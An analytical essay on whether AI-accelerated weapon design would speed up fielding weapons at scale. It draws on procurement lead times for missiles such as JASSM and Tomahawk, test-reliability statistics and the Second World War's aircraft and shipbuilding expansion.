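# Turning AI-generated weapon designs into fielded forces at scale

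## What lies between a weapon design and a fielded force?

Weapons production turns a design into equipment that armed forces can use in quantity. Engineers build and test prototypes, firms fit out factories and buy materials and parts, workers assemble the weapons, and military units learn to operate them. The firms, plants, workers and suppliers that do this for a country make up its defence industrial base. A country fights the first weeks of a war with the weapons it already has, but the longer the war lasts, the more it depends on the additional and replacement weapons its industry can produce.

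The subject now comes up in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) because AI may soon do much of the inventing. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do the cognitive work people do, at a competitive cost. Superintelligence means AI far better than the best people at nearly all cognitive work. Definitions of AGI differ in how much ability they require. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) requires AGI to match the most competent humans in every cognitive field, while *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, 2025 Senate testimony by Jim Mitre of the research organisation RAND, requires human-level ability or better across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. Both definitions concern cognitive ability, so a system could meet either one without being able to do physical work such as lifting a casting onto a lathe.

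### The claim and the objection

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that whoever leads in superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage. Billions of automated scientists and engineers would get through decades of military technology in a few years. Aschenbrenner compares this lead to the Gulf War of 1991, when a US-led coalition that was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology destroyed over 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31. Once AI solves robotics, robot factories would also multiply, and the leader's economy would grow by tens of percent a year and far outproduce its rival's, making "millions of missile interceptors; billions of drones". Aschenbrenner grants that unknown frictions could slow all this down, but still expects older militaries to be hopelessly outclassed within years.

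The Gulf War is an odd comparison for a claim about invention. The coalition could use its technological lead against Iraqi armour only because its guided bombs, stealth aircraft and better tank sights were already in service, with crews who had trained on them.

Sean Lavelle, a US Navy engineering officer writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, objects that AGI could draft plans and run simulations at great speed but could not by itself assemble components or measure the physical world. Lavelle argues that if intelligence becomes abundant, laboratories, test ranges and production lines will be the scarce resources. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum sketch a related view, that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons. Because robotics has advanced slowly compared with software, they see reason to doubt that AI would soon allow manufacture fast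 enough for domination.

Aschenbrenner could reply that the robot factories would supply what Lavelle says is missing. But the first robot factories are physical products too, and somebody has to design them, equip them and find them suppliers before they can multiply. The dispute is therefore largely about how long the first rounds of factory building take.

Some of the feared capabilities don't need to be manufactured. *Situational Awareness* also mentions superhuman hacking that could shut down an enemy's forces, and Mitre's example of a "wonder weapon" is a cyberattack so thorough that the victim cannot respond in kind. The objection applies to the interceptors and drones, but much less to these cyber capabilities.

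### From the drawing to the unit

Design is almost entirely information work. Engineers decide what the weapon must do, choose shapes and materials, run simulations, write software and produce drawings. AGI should speed this step more than any other. But Lavelle stresses that if an AI proposes a new material, a laboratory must still make a sample and measure it before anyone can rely on the prediction.

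Building a physical prototype takes workshop time. LUCAS, a cheap American attack drone modeled on the Iranian Shahed-136, took 18 months to go from concept to development, even though it is a small aircraft and its engineers could copy the Shahed's basic layout. The figure comes from *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?* (2026), by Jerry McGinn and A.J. Dilts of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute.

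Testing and qualification come next. Qualification tests show that a design, part or supplier meets its requirements before the military may use it. Planning a test and reading the results are information work, but flying the missile, firing the motor or leaving a part in a hot chamber can't be hurried, and ranges and chambers are limited. Small changes to proven weapons can also be delayed. In the U.S. Air Force's *Exhibit P-40, Budget Line Item Justification* (2023), a budget document for the JASSM cruise missile, a new version with a data link for changing targets in flight was delayed two years, from the 2022 order to the 2024 order, to meet requirements for working with the other services.

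Tooling is the equipment made for a particular product, such as moulds, jigs, fixtures and test benches. AI can design it, but machinists or machines still have to make and install it. Suppliers add further delay, because a missile maker buys most of its difficult parts from firms that buy from other firms, and the slowest part holds up the whole missile. An article from the National Defense University on past American attempts to raise munitions output lists the usual barriers as lack of capacity, obsolete parts, materials and components with long lead times, and bottlenecks that the Pentagon often cannot see. AI could help a good deal with finding bottlenecks, which is an information problem, but clearing them usually takes machinery and people.

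Once the line opens, output climbs gradually as the plant hires workers and resolves shortages. Finished weapons must then be accepted and shipped to the services, which have to learn to use them. A cruise missile is of little use until engineers have integrated it with particular aircraft. McGinn and Dilts add that commanders must know how, when and for what purpose to use a new weapon, and that they trust systems they have used before. Software could speed up some of that training, but it is harder to say how quickly people come to trust a weapon.

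Fighting then consumes the weapons, so a lasting force needs continuing production. Fighting also sends engineers back to the first step. Lavelle gives the example of the P-51 Mustang, an American Second World War fighter that had poor range and altitude performance until pilots' reports led engineers to fit the Merlin engine. An AI that could redesign a weapon overnight would be very valuable at this point, but each redesign also disturbs a running production line. Lavelle proposes paying now for flexible plants that can switch between designs, and buying cheap, short-lived weapons in steady quantities so that firms have a reason to keep such plants.

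Governments can stall almost any step between a weapon design and a fielded force. In *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, an interview by Jordan Schneider, former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz warns against equating a technical breakthrough with government adoption. He worries that American companies could lead in AI but China could adopt it sooner because of Washington's budgeting and bureaucracy.

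### What remains when design takes no time

The Pentagon publishes the delays it expects when it buys missiles, which allows a rough test of how much design time matters. *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* (2026), by Mark Cancian and Chris Park of CSIS, explains these delays. It was written after a war with Iran that used up between a third and a half of the American stock of several key missiles, according to CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions*. Cancian and Park use the example of the Joint Air-to-Surface Standoff Missile (JASSM), a long-range cruise missile that American bombers and fighters carry.

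| Delay | Starts with | Ends with | JASSM order, fiscal year 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative lead time | Money from Congress | Signed contract | 6 months |
| Production lead time | Signed contract | First delivery | 36 months |
| Full lot production time | First delivery | Last delivery | 11 months |

The American fiscal year 2027 began on 1 October 2026. Counting from that date, the contract comes in about April 2027, the first missile in about April 2030 and the last in about March 2031, 53 months after the fiscal year began. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Budget Plan Seeks to Boost Munitions* puts the request at 821 missiles, or roughly 75 a month between the first missile and the last.

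Design takes up hardly any of those 53 months. The Air Force has been buying JASSMs since the 2000s and had ordered more than 8,500 before fiscal 2022. Even if an AI had produced perfect drawings on the first day, the last missile would still arrive in 2031. Contract negotiation is also mostly information work, but if AI cut that time to zero as well, the wait would still be 47 months.

The 36 months cover more than the time it takes to make a missile. Cancian and Park note that the production lead time grows when orders exceed a contractor's capability, or when deliveries to allies come between American ones. The U.S. Air Force schedule from March 2023 looks very much like a queue. The missiles for fiscal 2022 arrive from February 2025 to January 2026, those for fiscal 2023 start arriving the next month, and those for fiscal 2024 start a year after that. A government could presumably cut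 some of the wait by paying to expand the production line, though the expansion would also take time. The wait has so far held steady, at 41 months in the 2023 plan (nine to contract and 32 more to first delivery) and 42 in the 2027 forecast, while the order has grown from 550 missiles to 821.

How long the later steps take also depends on the design. McGinn and Dilts put the manufacturing lead time for complex missiles such as Patriot, THAAD and Tomahawk at 25 to 51 months, and observe that the missiles' designers aimed for performance and gave little thought to production at scale. Anduril, by contrast, signed an agreement in May 2026 for a surface-launched version of its cheap Barracuda-500M cruise missile, and the Pentagon expects the first 1,000 in 2027. If that schedule holds, the thousandth missile will arrive less than 20 months after the agreement, while a Tomahawk contract takes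 34 months to produce its first missile. The comparison is loose because Barracuda is a less capable weapon, but it suggests that AI could save more time by producing designs that are easy to make than by producing designs quickly.

AI could save more design time on a wholly new and complicated weapon. The US Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reports in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) that the most expensive American programmes now take over 12 years on average to deliver a capability. Some of that time goes to engineering that AI could speed up, perhaps drastically. Programmes also lose time by starting with technologies that do not work yet. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programmes on a path meant to be rapid began with immature technologies. AI might well find the fixes sooner, but engineers would still have to build and test them.

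### Capacity, output and inventory

Capacity, output and inventory are easy to confuse in discussions of how many weapons a country can make. Capacity is what its factories could produce in a year, output is what they actually produce, and inventory is what the armed forces have in store. Cancian and Park distinguish the first two: "Capacity, however, does not equate to actual production."

Capacity is itself not a single number. American budget documents give three rates of output for each weapon:

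- The minimum sustaining rate keeps the production process going without a break.
- The 1-8-5 rate is output with one eight-hour shift a day, five days a week. The Pentagon treats it as the economical rate.
- The maximum rate is output with several shifts and the tooling that already exists. This is the capacity for a surge, meaning a time-limited rise in weapons output without converting the civilian economy.

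For the main JASSM version on order in 2024, the U.S. Air Force listed three production rates of 56, 56 and a maximum of 330 missiles a year. For another version it listed 120 at all three rates, so these numbers need some care, and Cancian and Park complain that reporting is inconsistent across weapons. A plant also can't switch to the maximum rate immediately. It must first hire more people and clear its supply bottlenecks, which takes money and time even when the buildings are already there.

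Tomahawk, the US Navy's long-range cruise missile, shows how far output can fall below capacity. Its maker, Raytheon, aims for a capacity of more than 1,000 a year. Recent output has been below 200 because the government ordered an average of only 86 a year over the past decade, and manufacturers build missiles only to order. Larger orders also take years to fill. The 785 Tomahawks that the Navy requested for fiscal 2027 should start arriving in March 2030. Announced plans are even further from output. Naval News' *LRASM and JASSM Production to Triple Under New US Air Force Contract* reports that the Air Force expects to buy more than 11,000 JASSMs and related anti-ship missiles over five to seven years, whereas JASSM purchases have averaged just under 500 a year.

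A country's inventory doesn't grow by a factory's full output when the factory also supplies other customers. Factories make about 650 of the newest Patriot interceptors a year, and only half go to the United States. The Pentagon recently sped up its own deliveries of THAAD interceptors, which shoot down ballistic missiles, by putting American orders ahead of those of allies. This added to American stocks without increasing production. The Army wants 857 THAAD interceptors for fiscal 2027, which would take almost nine years to build at the present maximum of 96 a year, or a little over two at the 400 a year that Lockheed Martin plans to reach with new facilities and tooling.

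*European Defence Readiness* (2025) uses an inventory target, a production rate and a production lead time to estimate how quickly European industry could rebuild stocks to their 1990 levels. The simplest way to combine such figures is:

time to reach the target = lead time + (target − present stock) ÷ yearly output

With a lead time of 34 months and output of 200 a year, closing a shortfall of 1,000 Tomahawks, about the number that American forces fired at Iran, would take 34 + 60 = 94 months, ignoring any missiles already on order. At 1,000 a year, it would take 34 + 12 = 46 months. Most of that is lead time, so doubling output to 2,000 a year would save only six more months, while halving the lead time would save 17. These estimates apply only in peacetime. In a war, the missiles fired each year have to be subtracted from output, and if units fire them faster than the line makes them,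 the stock never reaches its target.

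## Which steps from design to production can AI shorten?

Before the Pentagon can order a new weapon in quantities as large as its JASSM orders, the weapon has to get through detailed engineering, testing and qualification. AI already shortens some of this work, and so far it has saved the most time in the parts that engineers do on a computer.

### Detailed engineering and simulation

In detailed engineering, a team sets the layout of every part, simulates how the weapon heats up, bends and flies, then changes the layout and simulates again. A neural network can replace a slow simulation if it has learned to approximate the results. According to Defence Industry Europe's *Northrop Grumman uses AI to cut spacecraft design time*, the American weapons maker Northrop Grumman and its software partners cut the time needed to calculate how engine exhaust strikes a spacecraft from days to seconds.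 In an article from the simulation trade body NTSA, the software firm Luminary claims that training such a network now takes a week instead of years.

AI can also propose the layout. GE Aerospace (2026) reports that its generative AI app laid out a hypersonic ramjet, an engine for very fast missiles and aircraft, in seconds instead of the usual weeks or months. All these figures come from the companies themselves, and GE's covers only a preliminary layout. Learned approximations also become less reliable the further a design departs from the examples the network learned from, which limits their use for radically new designs.

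American nuclear weapons laboratories used AI to help develop Aires Tide, an 11-foot cone built to measure the heat and vibration that a warhead meets on its way to a target. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests*, designing, building and testing several vehicles took five months, from October 2025 to March 2026, instead of the usual two years or so. The project's lead, Daniel Turner, says in SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering* that the team connected an AI to its simulation software. An engineer could ask for a structure that held the payload in a certain place without overheating, and the AI would run the models, compare the results and offer several options. The team 3D-printed the fuselage from a nickel alloy in less than six days.

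The NNSA (2026), which oversees the laboratories, says the project was seven times faster than traditional manufacturing, though five months is closer to five times faster than two years. The team dropped two smaller versions from 32,000 feet in May 2026, after the five months had ended. The drops didn't reproduce the heat of re-entry, so they could not test the vehicle in the conditions it is meant to measure. Sandia describes Aires Tide as a concept demonstrator that is not meant for production.

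### A cruise missile in 16 weeks

The Rapidly Adaptable Affordable Cruise Missile (RAACM), which is about the size of a 500-pound bomb, is a closer test because its makers do want to produce it in quantity. CoAspire, a small Virginia firm, is the prime contractor. Divergent, a Californian company that 3D-prints metal structures, supplies the fuselage, wings and fins.

In a joint announcement with its partner, Divergent (2025) claims that the RAACM cruise missile went from "clean sheet to first flight in 16 weeks". The plan was to have the first printed structures within 10 weeks and to begin ground tests of complete test missiles within 14. Divergent credits AI-driven design, 3D printing and robotic assembly together, so it is hard to tell how much time AI saved. For comparison, Lockheed Martin's *The CMMT Fast Track to Flight* reports that the company's own compact cruise missile took 10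 months from initial concept design to first flight. Divergent (2026) claims an even shorter time, 71 days, for a prototype strike aircraft called Venom, but its partner Mach Industries reused electronics and simulation software from aircraft that had already flown.

RAACM took 16 weeks to go from a clean sheet to a test flight, which is still a long way from volume production. An opinion article in The Daily Signal nevertheless cites it and claims that weapons are now "fielded in weeks rather than years". The companies announced the flight on 24 April 2025, so work must have begun by early January of that year. In late 2025, the Air Force chose RAACM for a development agreement that included fitting it to Air Force aircraft and flying it from them (CoAspire, 2026). In July 2026 the Pentagon reached framework agreements with CoAspire and two other makers of cheap cruise missiles. *US Air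 Force turns to cheaper cruise missiles* (Scanlon, 2026) explains that these agreements set terms but include no orders, and that the missiles still had to complete testing and qualification. By then at least 18 months had passed since the clean sheet, and the 16 weeks made up at most about a fifth of that time.

Some of the remaining time presumably went on contracts and budgets. Production can also start before testing ends. CoAspire's chief executive told Defense Daily in April 2026 that RAACM was already in production for a US government customer (*CoAspire Unveils Extended Range Affordable Cruise Missile*, 2026). Planned production is much larger. CoAspire expects the Air Force programme to deliver 28,000 missiles from all makers in its first five years, if Congress pays for them.

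Militarnyi's *US Seeks Manufacturers for Over 1,000 ERAM Missiles Developed for Ukraine* (2026) describes an Air Force request in November for more than 1,000 cheap cruise missiles within 15 months of a contract, with deliveries starting within three months. The equivalent wait for JASSM is 36 months. A firm probably could not meet the three-month deadline without a production line already running.

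### Designing for the machines that exist

A designer who wants the longest possible range from a missile of a given size will choose thin walls, light alloys and parts that fit together very closely. Each choice may require a special mould, a scarce machine or a supplier with unusual skills, and the military must then qualify that supplier's product. Design for manufacture starts instead with the machines, materials and parts that factories can readily get. The designer accepts a heavier or shorter-ranged missile so that factories can deliver more of them sooner.

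CoAspire's *Rapidly Adaptable Affordable Cruise Missile (RAACM)* describes a missile designed for 3D printing so that its assembly needs no tooling. The company also gave it the dimensions of an existing guided bomb so that any aircraft able to carry the bomb could carry the missile. Making a missile easier to produce doesn't always reduce its performance, and CoAspire says that the printed fuselage leaves more room for fuel. But the Air Force does give up some capability when it buys cheap missiles. Scanlon puts JASSM at more than $1.3 million and the target for the new missiles at about $218,000, so the Air Force could buy about six for the price of one JASSM. On cost alone, the cheap missile is the better buy if it is more than a sixth as effective as JASSM, which it might not be against a heavily defended target.

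AI should be good at this kind of compromise, because software can search thousands of layouts under many constraints. Engineers could list the printers, alloys and engines they have and ask for the best missile they can build with them, or for one that avoids a scarce mineral. But they have to specify these constraints. The Aires Tide team found that outside firms could not print its fuselage at the size and speed it needed, so the design depended on a machine that few others could offer.

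Printing removes the wait for tooling, and a new version of a missile doesn't require new moulds, but output depends on the number of printers. Axios' *America's arsenal of tomorrow* (2026) reports that each of Divergent's printers can make hundreds of missile airframes a year. At 300 each, about 27 printers could make 8,000 airframes, the most the Air Force intends to buy in a year under its new programme. Divergent has announced a second factory that could make more than 30,000 airframes a year. The company aims to start producing the middle section of the Tomahawk there in the first half of 2027, according to Insinna's *3D printing company Divergent to produce Tomahawk structure at new factory* (2026).

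An airframe is only the shell of a missile. The engine, guidance and warhead come from other companies, and CoAspire has 56 first-tier suppliers. If printed airframes become plentiful, the shortage will move to engines and energetics (explosives and propellants).

### Tests that resist acceleration

AI can help much more with planning physical tests than with speeding them up. For example, many missiles burn a solid propellant, a rubbery material packed with oxidiser, which slowly hardens in storage and can crack. A crack exposes more surface to the flame and may burst the motor. Engineers speed up the ageing by keeping samples in hot chambers. By a common rule of thumb, chemical reactions double in speed with every 10°C, so 40 extra degrees make them 2⁴ = 16 times faster, and ten years of ageing takes about seven and a half months. A much hotter chamber would save more time, but it could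 also start reactions that never happen in ordinary storage, which would make the results misleading. A government at war might reasonably skip much of this wait, since a missile that its forces will fire within months doesn't need to last ten years.

New suppliers face a similar delay. Breaking Defense's *With the boom for solid rocket motors for missiles* (2026) reports that Helicon, which plans to make a propellant ingredient, will need 18 months to two years after it receives funding to qualify production and start supplying customers. Qualification can get faster without AI. Northrop Grumman tests new materials and suppliers in a yearly demonstration motor. In SpaceNews' *Northrop Grumman says industry ready to scale solid rocket production*, an executive credits this with helping new designs reach qualification testing in 12 to 18 months, down from up to three years.

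Live firings are slow because each one uses up a missile and needs time on a range. The Air Force cut the planned test flights of its Hypersonic Attack Cruise Missile from seven to five, but officials still told the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) that their schedule had "effectively zero margin". Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to ‘struggle’ with key weapons development timelines* (2026) reports that they warned one serious failure would probably prevent the programme from finishing all five in time. Parts for testing old missiles can also run short, and the GAO warns that the Air Force must carefully manage its supply for flight tests of the Minuteman III, a nuclear missile that may have to serve until 2050.

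Rare failures are harder still, because a test programme has to be large before it is likely to catch one. Suppose that each missile works with probability R and that one firing doesn't affect another. The chance that n firings in a row all succeed is then Rⁿ. If that chance is only 5%, a missile with reliability R would seldom produce such a run, and engineers who see one can state with 95% confidence that the true reliability is at least R. For any confidence level C, the rule is:

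Rⁿ = 1 − C, so n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(R)

Benedict (1968) sets out the first form in *Reliability-Confidence Combinations for Small-Sample Tests of Aerospace Ordnance Items*, and Jose (2023) gives the second. To show 95% reliability at 95% confidence, the missile must pass 59 tests with no failures, since the required number of tests is n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.95) = 58.4, rounded up.

| Reliability to be shown | Successes in a row for 90% confidence | Successes in a row for 95% confidence |
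|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11 | 14 |
| 90% | 22 | 29 |
| 95% | 45 | 59 |
| 99% | 230 | 299 |

A single failure raises the number of firings required from 59 to 93. At $218,000 a missile, 299 firings would use up $65 million worth of missiles, all of which would have to be built first. If all five flights of the hypersonic missile succeed, they will show with 95% confidence only that it works at least 55% of the time.

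Engineers therefore also test components separately and measure how close each one comes to failing, instead of recording only a pass or a fail. Benedict estimates that such measurements could reduce the number of samples to about six, but only if engineers assume a particular statistical distribution. He warns that extending this assumption to very rare failures may be grossly misleading. Better AI simulations could supply more indirect evidence, but they would still miss a fault that nobody had put into the model, such as a bad batch of adhesive. Frequent redesign adds to the problem because earlier firings provide little evidence about a part that has since changed.

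Buyers of cheap weapons can reduce the number of test firings they need by accepting lower reliability. Showing 80% reliability takes 14 successful firings, compared with 59 for 95%, and a buyer can make up for the difference by buying about 19% more missiles. This would save far more test time than any simulation has yet, but it would not be acceptable for faults that could kill the crew carrying the missile.

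### Running the factory

Planning a production line means deciding the order of the work, assigning it to machines and writing instructions for each job. Poor instructions can delay a weapon. Breaking Defense reports that the second battery of the US Army's Dark Eagle hypersonic missile will arrive at least six months late, partly because of "missing, inconsistent, and unclear work standards for missile production". AI could plausibly help. Divergent's software already generates manufacturing instructions from the design and assigns them to machines. X-Bow, which makes rocket motors, is adopting an AI system from Lockheed Martin to improve its control of propellant manufacture and free up engineers' time, according to ASDNews' *X-Bow 1st to Deploy LM's Secure AI for Rocket Production* (2025).

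Lavelle's article for the Modern War Institute explains why AI-generated designs might not be enough to field weapons at scale, even with AGI. He cites Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers find many intellectual tasks easier than physical ones that people do without thinking. An AI might design a brilliant missile, but a factory would still have to rearrange its assembly line, find raw materials and hire skilled tradespeople. General-purpose robots are clumsy at much of this work.

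AI could design weapons that need less of this work, and could also run the factory. Defense One's *Could this breakthrough in robot manufacturing reshape warfare?* describes a 2025 research paper that proposes something close to this. AI agents would prepare the design for printing, schedule the machines, adjust the process from sensor readings and direct robots to finish the parts. Bingbing Li, one of the paper's authors, hopes to bring human operation "down to or close to zero", with people supervising the robots and helping them with unexpected problems.

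RAACM's designers avoided the time spent on tooling by choosing a missile whose assembly needs none. Lavelle would probably agree with this approach, since he recommends research into 3D printing and robotics for the same purpose. Automating production is still mostly a proposal, and Defense One cautions that how far it can go will depend greatly on the complexity of the product. A printed airframe is fairly easy to automate, but a rocket motor contains kilograms or tonnes of explosive material that a robot must handle safely. Even a fully automatic factory would have to wait for propellant samples to age and for missiles to be flight-tested.

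## How fast did industry mass-produce weapons in the Second World War?

The Second World War is the best record of full mobilisation, the conversion of civilian industry to war production. The largest expansion was in the United States, which built about 2,000 military aircraft in 1939 and more than 96,000 in 1944. American firms had begun designing most of those aircraft before they had the factories to mass-produce them, so the war is a reasonable guide to how long the steps after design can take.

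### Output by year

The official history The Army Air Forces in World War II, in *The Production Record*, compares the number of military aircraft that four of the main powers built:

| Year | United States | Germany | Britain | Japan | US airframe weight (million pounds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 2,141 | 8,295 | 7,940 | 4,467 | – |
| 1940 | 6,086 | 10,826 | 15,049 | 4,768 | 25 |
| 1941 | 19,433 | 11,776 | 20,094 | 5,088 | 90 |
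| 1942 | 47,836 | 15,556 | 23,672 | 8,861 | 315 |
| 1943 | 85,898 | 25,527 | 26,263 | 16,693 | 759 |
| 1944 | 96,318 | 39,807 | 26,461 | 28,180 | 1,101 |

Weight is a better measure of aircraft production than numbers. American output rose about 16-fold in numbers between 1940 and 1944 but 45-fold in weight, because the country moved to heavy bombers. German output more than tripled in numbers after 1941, but the average airframe shrank from about 7,000 pounds to little more than 4,000 as factories switched to small fighters, many of which hardly flew.

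American shipyards delivered roughly 1 million deadweight tons of merchant ships in 1941, 8 million in 1942, 19 million in 1943 and 16 million in 1944. The economist Raymond Goldsmith estimated in 1946 that American output of combat munitions of all kinds, measured in 1944 prices, was about $4.5 billion in 1941, $20 billion in 1942, $38 billion in 1943 and $42 billion in 1944. In both cases, the steep growth was over by 1944.

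### Orders before Pearl Harbor

The expansion began well before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Britain and France started ordering American aircraft in 1938 and paid to extend the plants. *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, from The Army Air Forces in World War II, estimates that this money made American production peak as much as a year earlier.

President Roosevelt asked for 50,000 aircraft in May 1940, but contracting almost stopped that summer. Congress had cut the permitted profit from 12% to 8%, and manufacturers also wanted faster tax write-offs for factories that might be useless after the emergency. Seven weeks after Congress provided $400 million for 4,000 aircraft, the War Department had signed contracts for 33 of them. In October, Congress gave the manufacturers most of what they wanted. Better designs would not have ended the dispute sooner, because it was about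 profit and taxes.

When Pearl Harbor was attacked, none of the combat-aircraft plants authorised since June 1940 had produced an aircraft, and none reached full production before 1943. Older plants, many enlarged for the British and French orders, were the main source of aircraft in the first year of the war. Monthly US output peaked at 9,113 aircraft in March 1944, which was 46 months after Roosevelt's request.

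### Willow Run

At its Willow Run plant in Michigan, Ford tried to build a four-engined bomber, the B-24, the way it built cars. Henry Ford had announced in 1940 that the company could make 1,000 aircraft of a standard design a day.

Ford broke ground on its Willow Run plant on 18 April 1941 and finished its first B-24 there on 10 September 1942, almost 17 months later, according to a *Chronology* of the plant and its workers' housing. That was a normal pace, since new assembly plants took 18 months on average to produce their first acceptable aircraft. But Willow Run made only 24 bombers in 1942, according to factory records in the Army Air Forces' *Aircraft and Equipment*. Consolidated, which had designed the B-24, made 1,123 that year at its San Diego plant.

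Part of the problem was that the Army kept changing the design. The Washtenaw Voice's *Ypsilanti’s oldest claim to fame* reports eight sets of changes between September 1940 and December 1941, while Ford was trying to plan how to make the parts. Workers also lacked housing. Some camped near the plant until the police evicted them, and the first public dormitories opened only in February 1943, when Ford already employed 37,000 people there. A Senate committee under Harry Truman began investigating the plant that month. In April Ford agreed to move some of the work to other manufacturers, and in September the Army's procurement command seriously suggested that the government take over management of the plant.

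Production then rose quickly, to 1,291 bombers in 1943 and 3,991 in 1944. The official history puts the peak at 428 in August 1944, 40 months after Ford broke ground. The *Chronology* puts it in March, at one bomber every 63 minutes. The dates may differ because the *Chronology* also counts the kits that Ford sent elsewhere for assembly. Its total of 8,685 bombers is almost exactly the number of complete aircraft plus the 1,893 kits.

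Employment at Willow Run fell by a third between June 1943 and June 1944, while output rose sharply. Subcontractors had taken over some of the work, but the plant must also have become far more efficient. In its best month, it produced half as much airframe weight as the entire German industry did in its own best month. By August 1944, US aircraft output was falling because the government needed fewer aircraft.

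### Liberty ships

The Liberty ship was a plain cargo vessel designed mainly to be built quickly, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *SS Patrick Henry*. The Roosevelt administration ordered an initial 200 emergency ships at the beginning of 1941. The Maritime Commission, which ran the programme, saved time by modifying the design of a British ship. Eighteen American yards built 2,708 Liberties, according to Invention & Technology's *The Ships That Broke Hitler’s Blockade*.

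The first Liberty ship, the *Patrick Henry*, took 244 days from keel-laying to delivery at the end of 1941. Time reported that in 1942 an Oregon yard run by the industrialist Henry Kaiser delivered one in 48 days, less than a month after winning official praise for one that took 78. Kaiser credited prefabrication. Workers assembled large sections elsewhere in the yard and joined them on the slipway, so the time since keel-laying no longer included much of the work. In the most extreme case, a yard launched the *Robert E. Peary* in under five days, but that was a publicity stunt using sections prepared in advance.

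Labour hours are a fairer measure than building time, and they improved less. The labour hours needed to build a Liberty ship fell by 55% between December 1941 and December 1944, while the record building time had already fallen by 80%. The programme also needed many more workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1944) counted 63,000 shipbuilding workers in January 1935 and 1,722,000 in December 1943.

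### The learning curve and its critics

Economists often use the Liberty ships as an example of a learning curve, the steady fall in unit cost or labour as cumulative output grows. The aircraft engineer T. P. Wright, who later helped to plan the wartime expansion, described the pattern in 1936:

cost of unit n = cost of unit 1 × n^(−b)

The exponent b determines how quickly costs fall. If each doubling of cumulative output cuts the cost by 20%, then 2^(−b) = 0.8 and b is about 0.32. The thousandth unit, which comes after about ten doublings, therefore costs 1,000^(−0.32) times as much as the first, or about 11%. Most of that saving comes early, and cutting the cost by another 20% takes another thousand units.

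Wartime savings could be larger than this. Boeing's Seattle plant needed 35,400 hours of labour for a B-17 bomber in January 1943, including subcontracted work, and 18,600 a year later. Over that year, its cumulative output since the start of 1940 grew from about 1,460 bombers to 3,800, or 1.4 doublings. A 20% saving per doubling would have reduced the labour only to about 26,000 hours. Either Boeing learned unusually fast or something besides practice was cutting the hours.

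In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, Peter Thompson (2001) found evidence that the shipyards' productivity gains had causes other than learning. He used records from the National Archives to add capital investment and ship quality to the usual calculation. Including investment changed the estimated rate of learning, and part of the productivity gain came at the expense of quality. An earlier draft, Thompson (1997), looked closely at Calship, one of the largest yards. Output per worker there rose along with equipment per worker and with the chance that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to threaten its crew.

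The source of the wartime production gains matters when projecting the cost of an AI-designed weapon. Workers gain practice at no extra cost as they produce, and AI might spread what they learn between factories much faster than people could. But to the extent that the gains came from cranes and welding equipment, somebody had to build and pay for that equipment first. A government can also speed up production by tolerating more defects, but this is different from learning to produce more efficiently.

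Mobilisation was inefficient in other ways. *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* estimates that total factor productivity in manufacturing (output relative to labour and capital combined) fell by 3.7% a year between 1941 and 1944. This is compatible with Boeing's rapid improvement, because a plant can get much better at building bombers while the economy as a whole loses efficiency by moving people and machines out of work they already did well.

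### Did output follow investment by two to three years?

For individual factories, it mostly did. The Army Air Forces in World War II gives average times for different ways of adding capacity:

| Change | Months to full operation |
|---|---|
| Building a new aircraft assembly plant | 31 |
| Switching a working plant to a different aircraft | 28 |
| Building a new engine plant | 23 |
| Converting a car-engine plant to aircraft engines | about 23 |
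| Enlarging a working assembly plant | 21 |

Converting an engine plant saved little or no time because the special machinery took about as long to make as a new building. Machinery and equipment accounted for 61% of the money that the Army Air Forces oversaw for plant expansion, and buildings for 35%.

A plant's first deliveries were a poor guide to when it would reach full production. The government signed contracts for four big bomber plants in early 1941, and in December 1942 they were still running at 20% of capacity or less. USO's *Detroit Defied Reality to Help Win World War II* reports that William Knudsen, the car executive whom Roosevelt put in charge of production, had allowed 18 months to get the tools in place and another 18 to reach peak output. That estimate was about right for Willow Run but too pessimistic for the average plant.

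The rule works less well for the country as a whole. American aircraft output more than tripled in 1941, before the new plants had produced anything, because existing plants could add shifts and floor space. The peak in March 1944 was partly a choice. By late 1943 the country had more factories and machine tools than its munitions orders required, so nobody knows how high output could have gone.

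For seven of its main combat aircraft, the official history also gives the month of a first flight that came before production began. These aircraft took an average of 20 months from the start of design to the first flight and another 25 months to the 500th delivery. Small peacetime orders caused some of the later delay, but the P-47 fighter and the B-29 bomber, both begun in mid-1940, still took 19 and 22 months to get from first flight to 500th delivery. If AI had produced all seven designs overnight, the wait for 500 aircraft would still have been about two years.

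The aircraft industry thought its wartime expansion had been too slow to rely on again. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Aviation Facts and Figures 1945* (1945) warned that in a third world war the United States would have to repeat the "miracle" in one year instead of five.

### What made it possible, and what is left

The United States had a huge car industry to convert. In early 1941 the car companies said that only 10 to 15% of their machine tools could make munitions. The government stopped passenger car production after January 1942, and by June about 66% of the tools were being used for war work. Car companies went on to build more than half of all American aircraft engines, although aircraft firms still assembled most of the aircraft. The country now makes about ten million cars and trucks a year, roughly twice as many as in 1941, so it still has a large car industry it could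 convert. Car plants would probably be most useful for making small engines and the bodies of cheap missiles, and much less useful for making explosives. American commercial shipyards, however, now build very little compared with China's.

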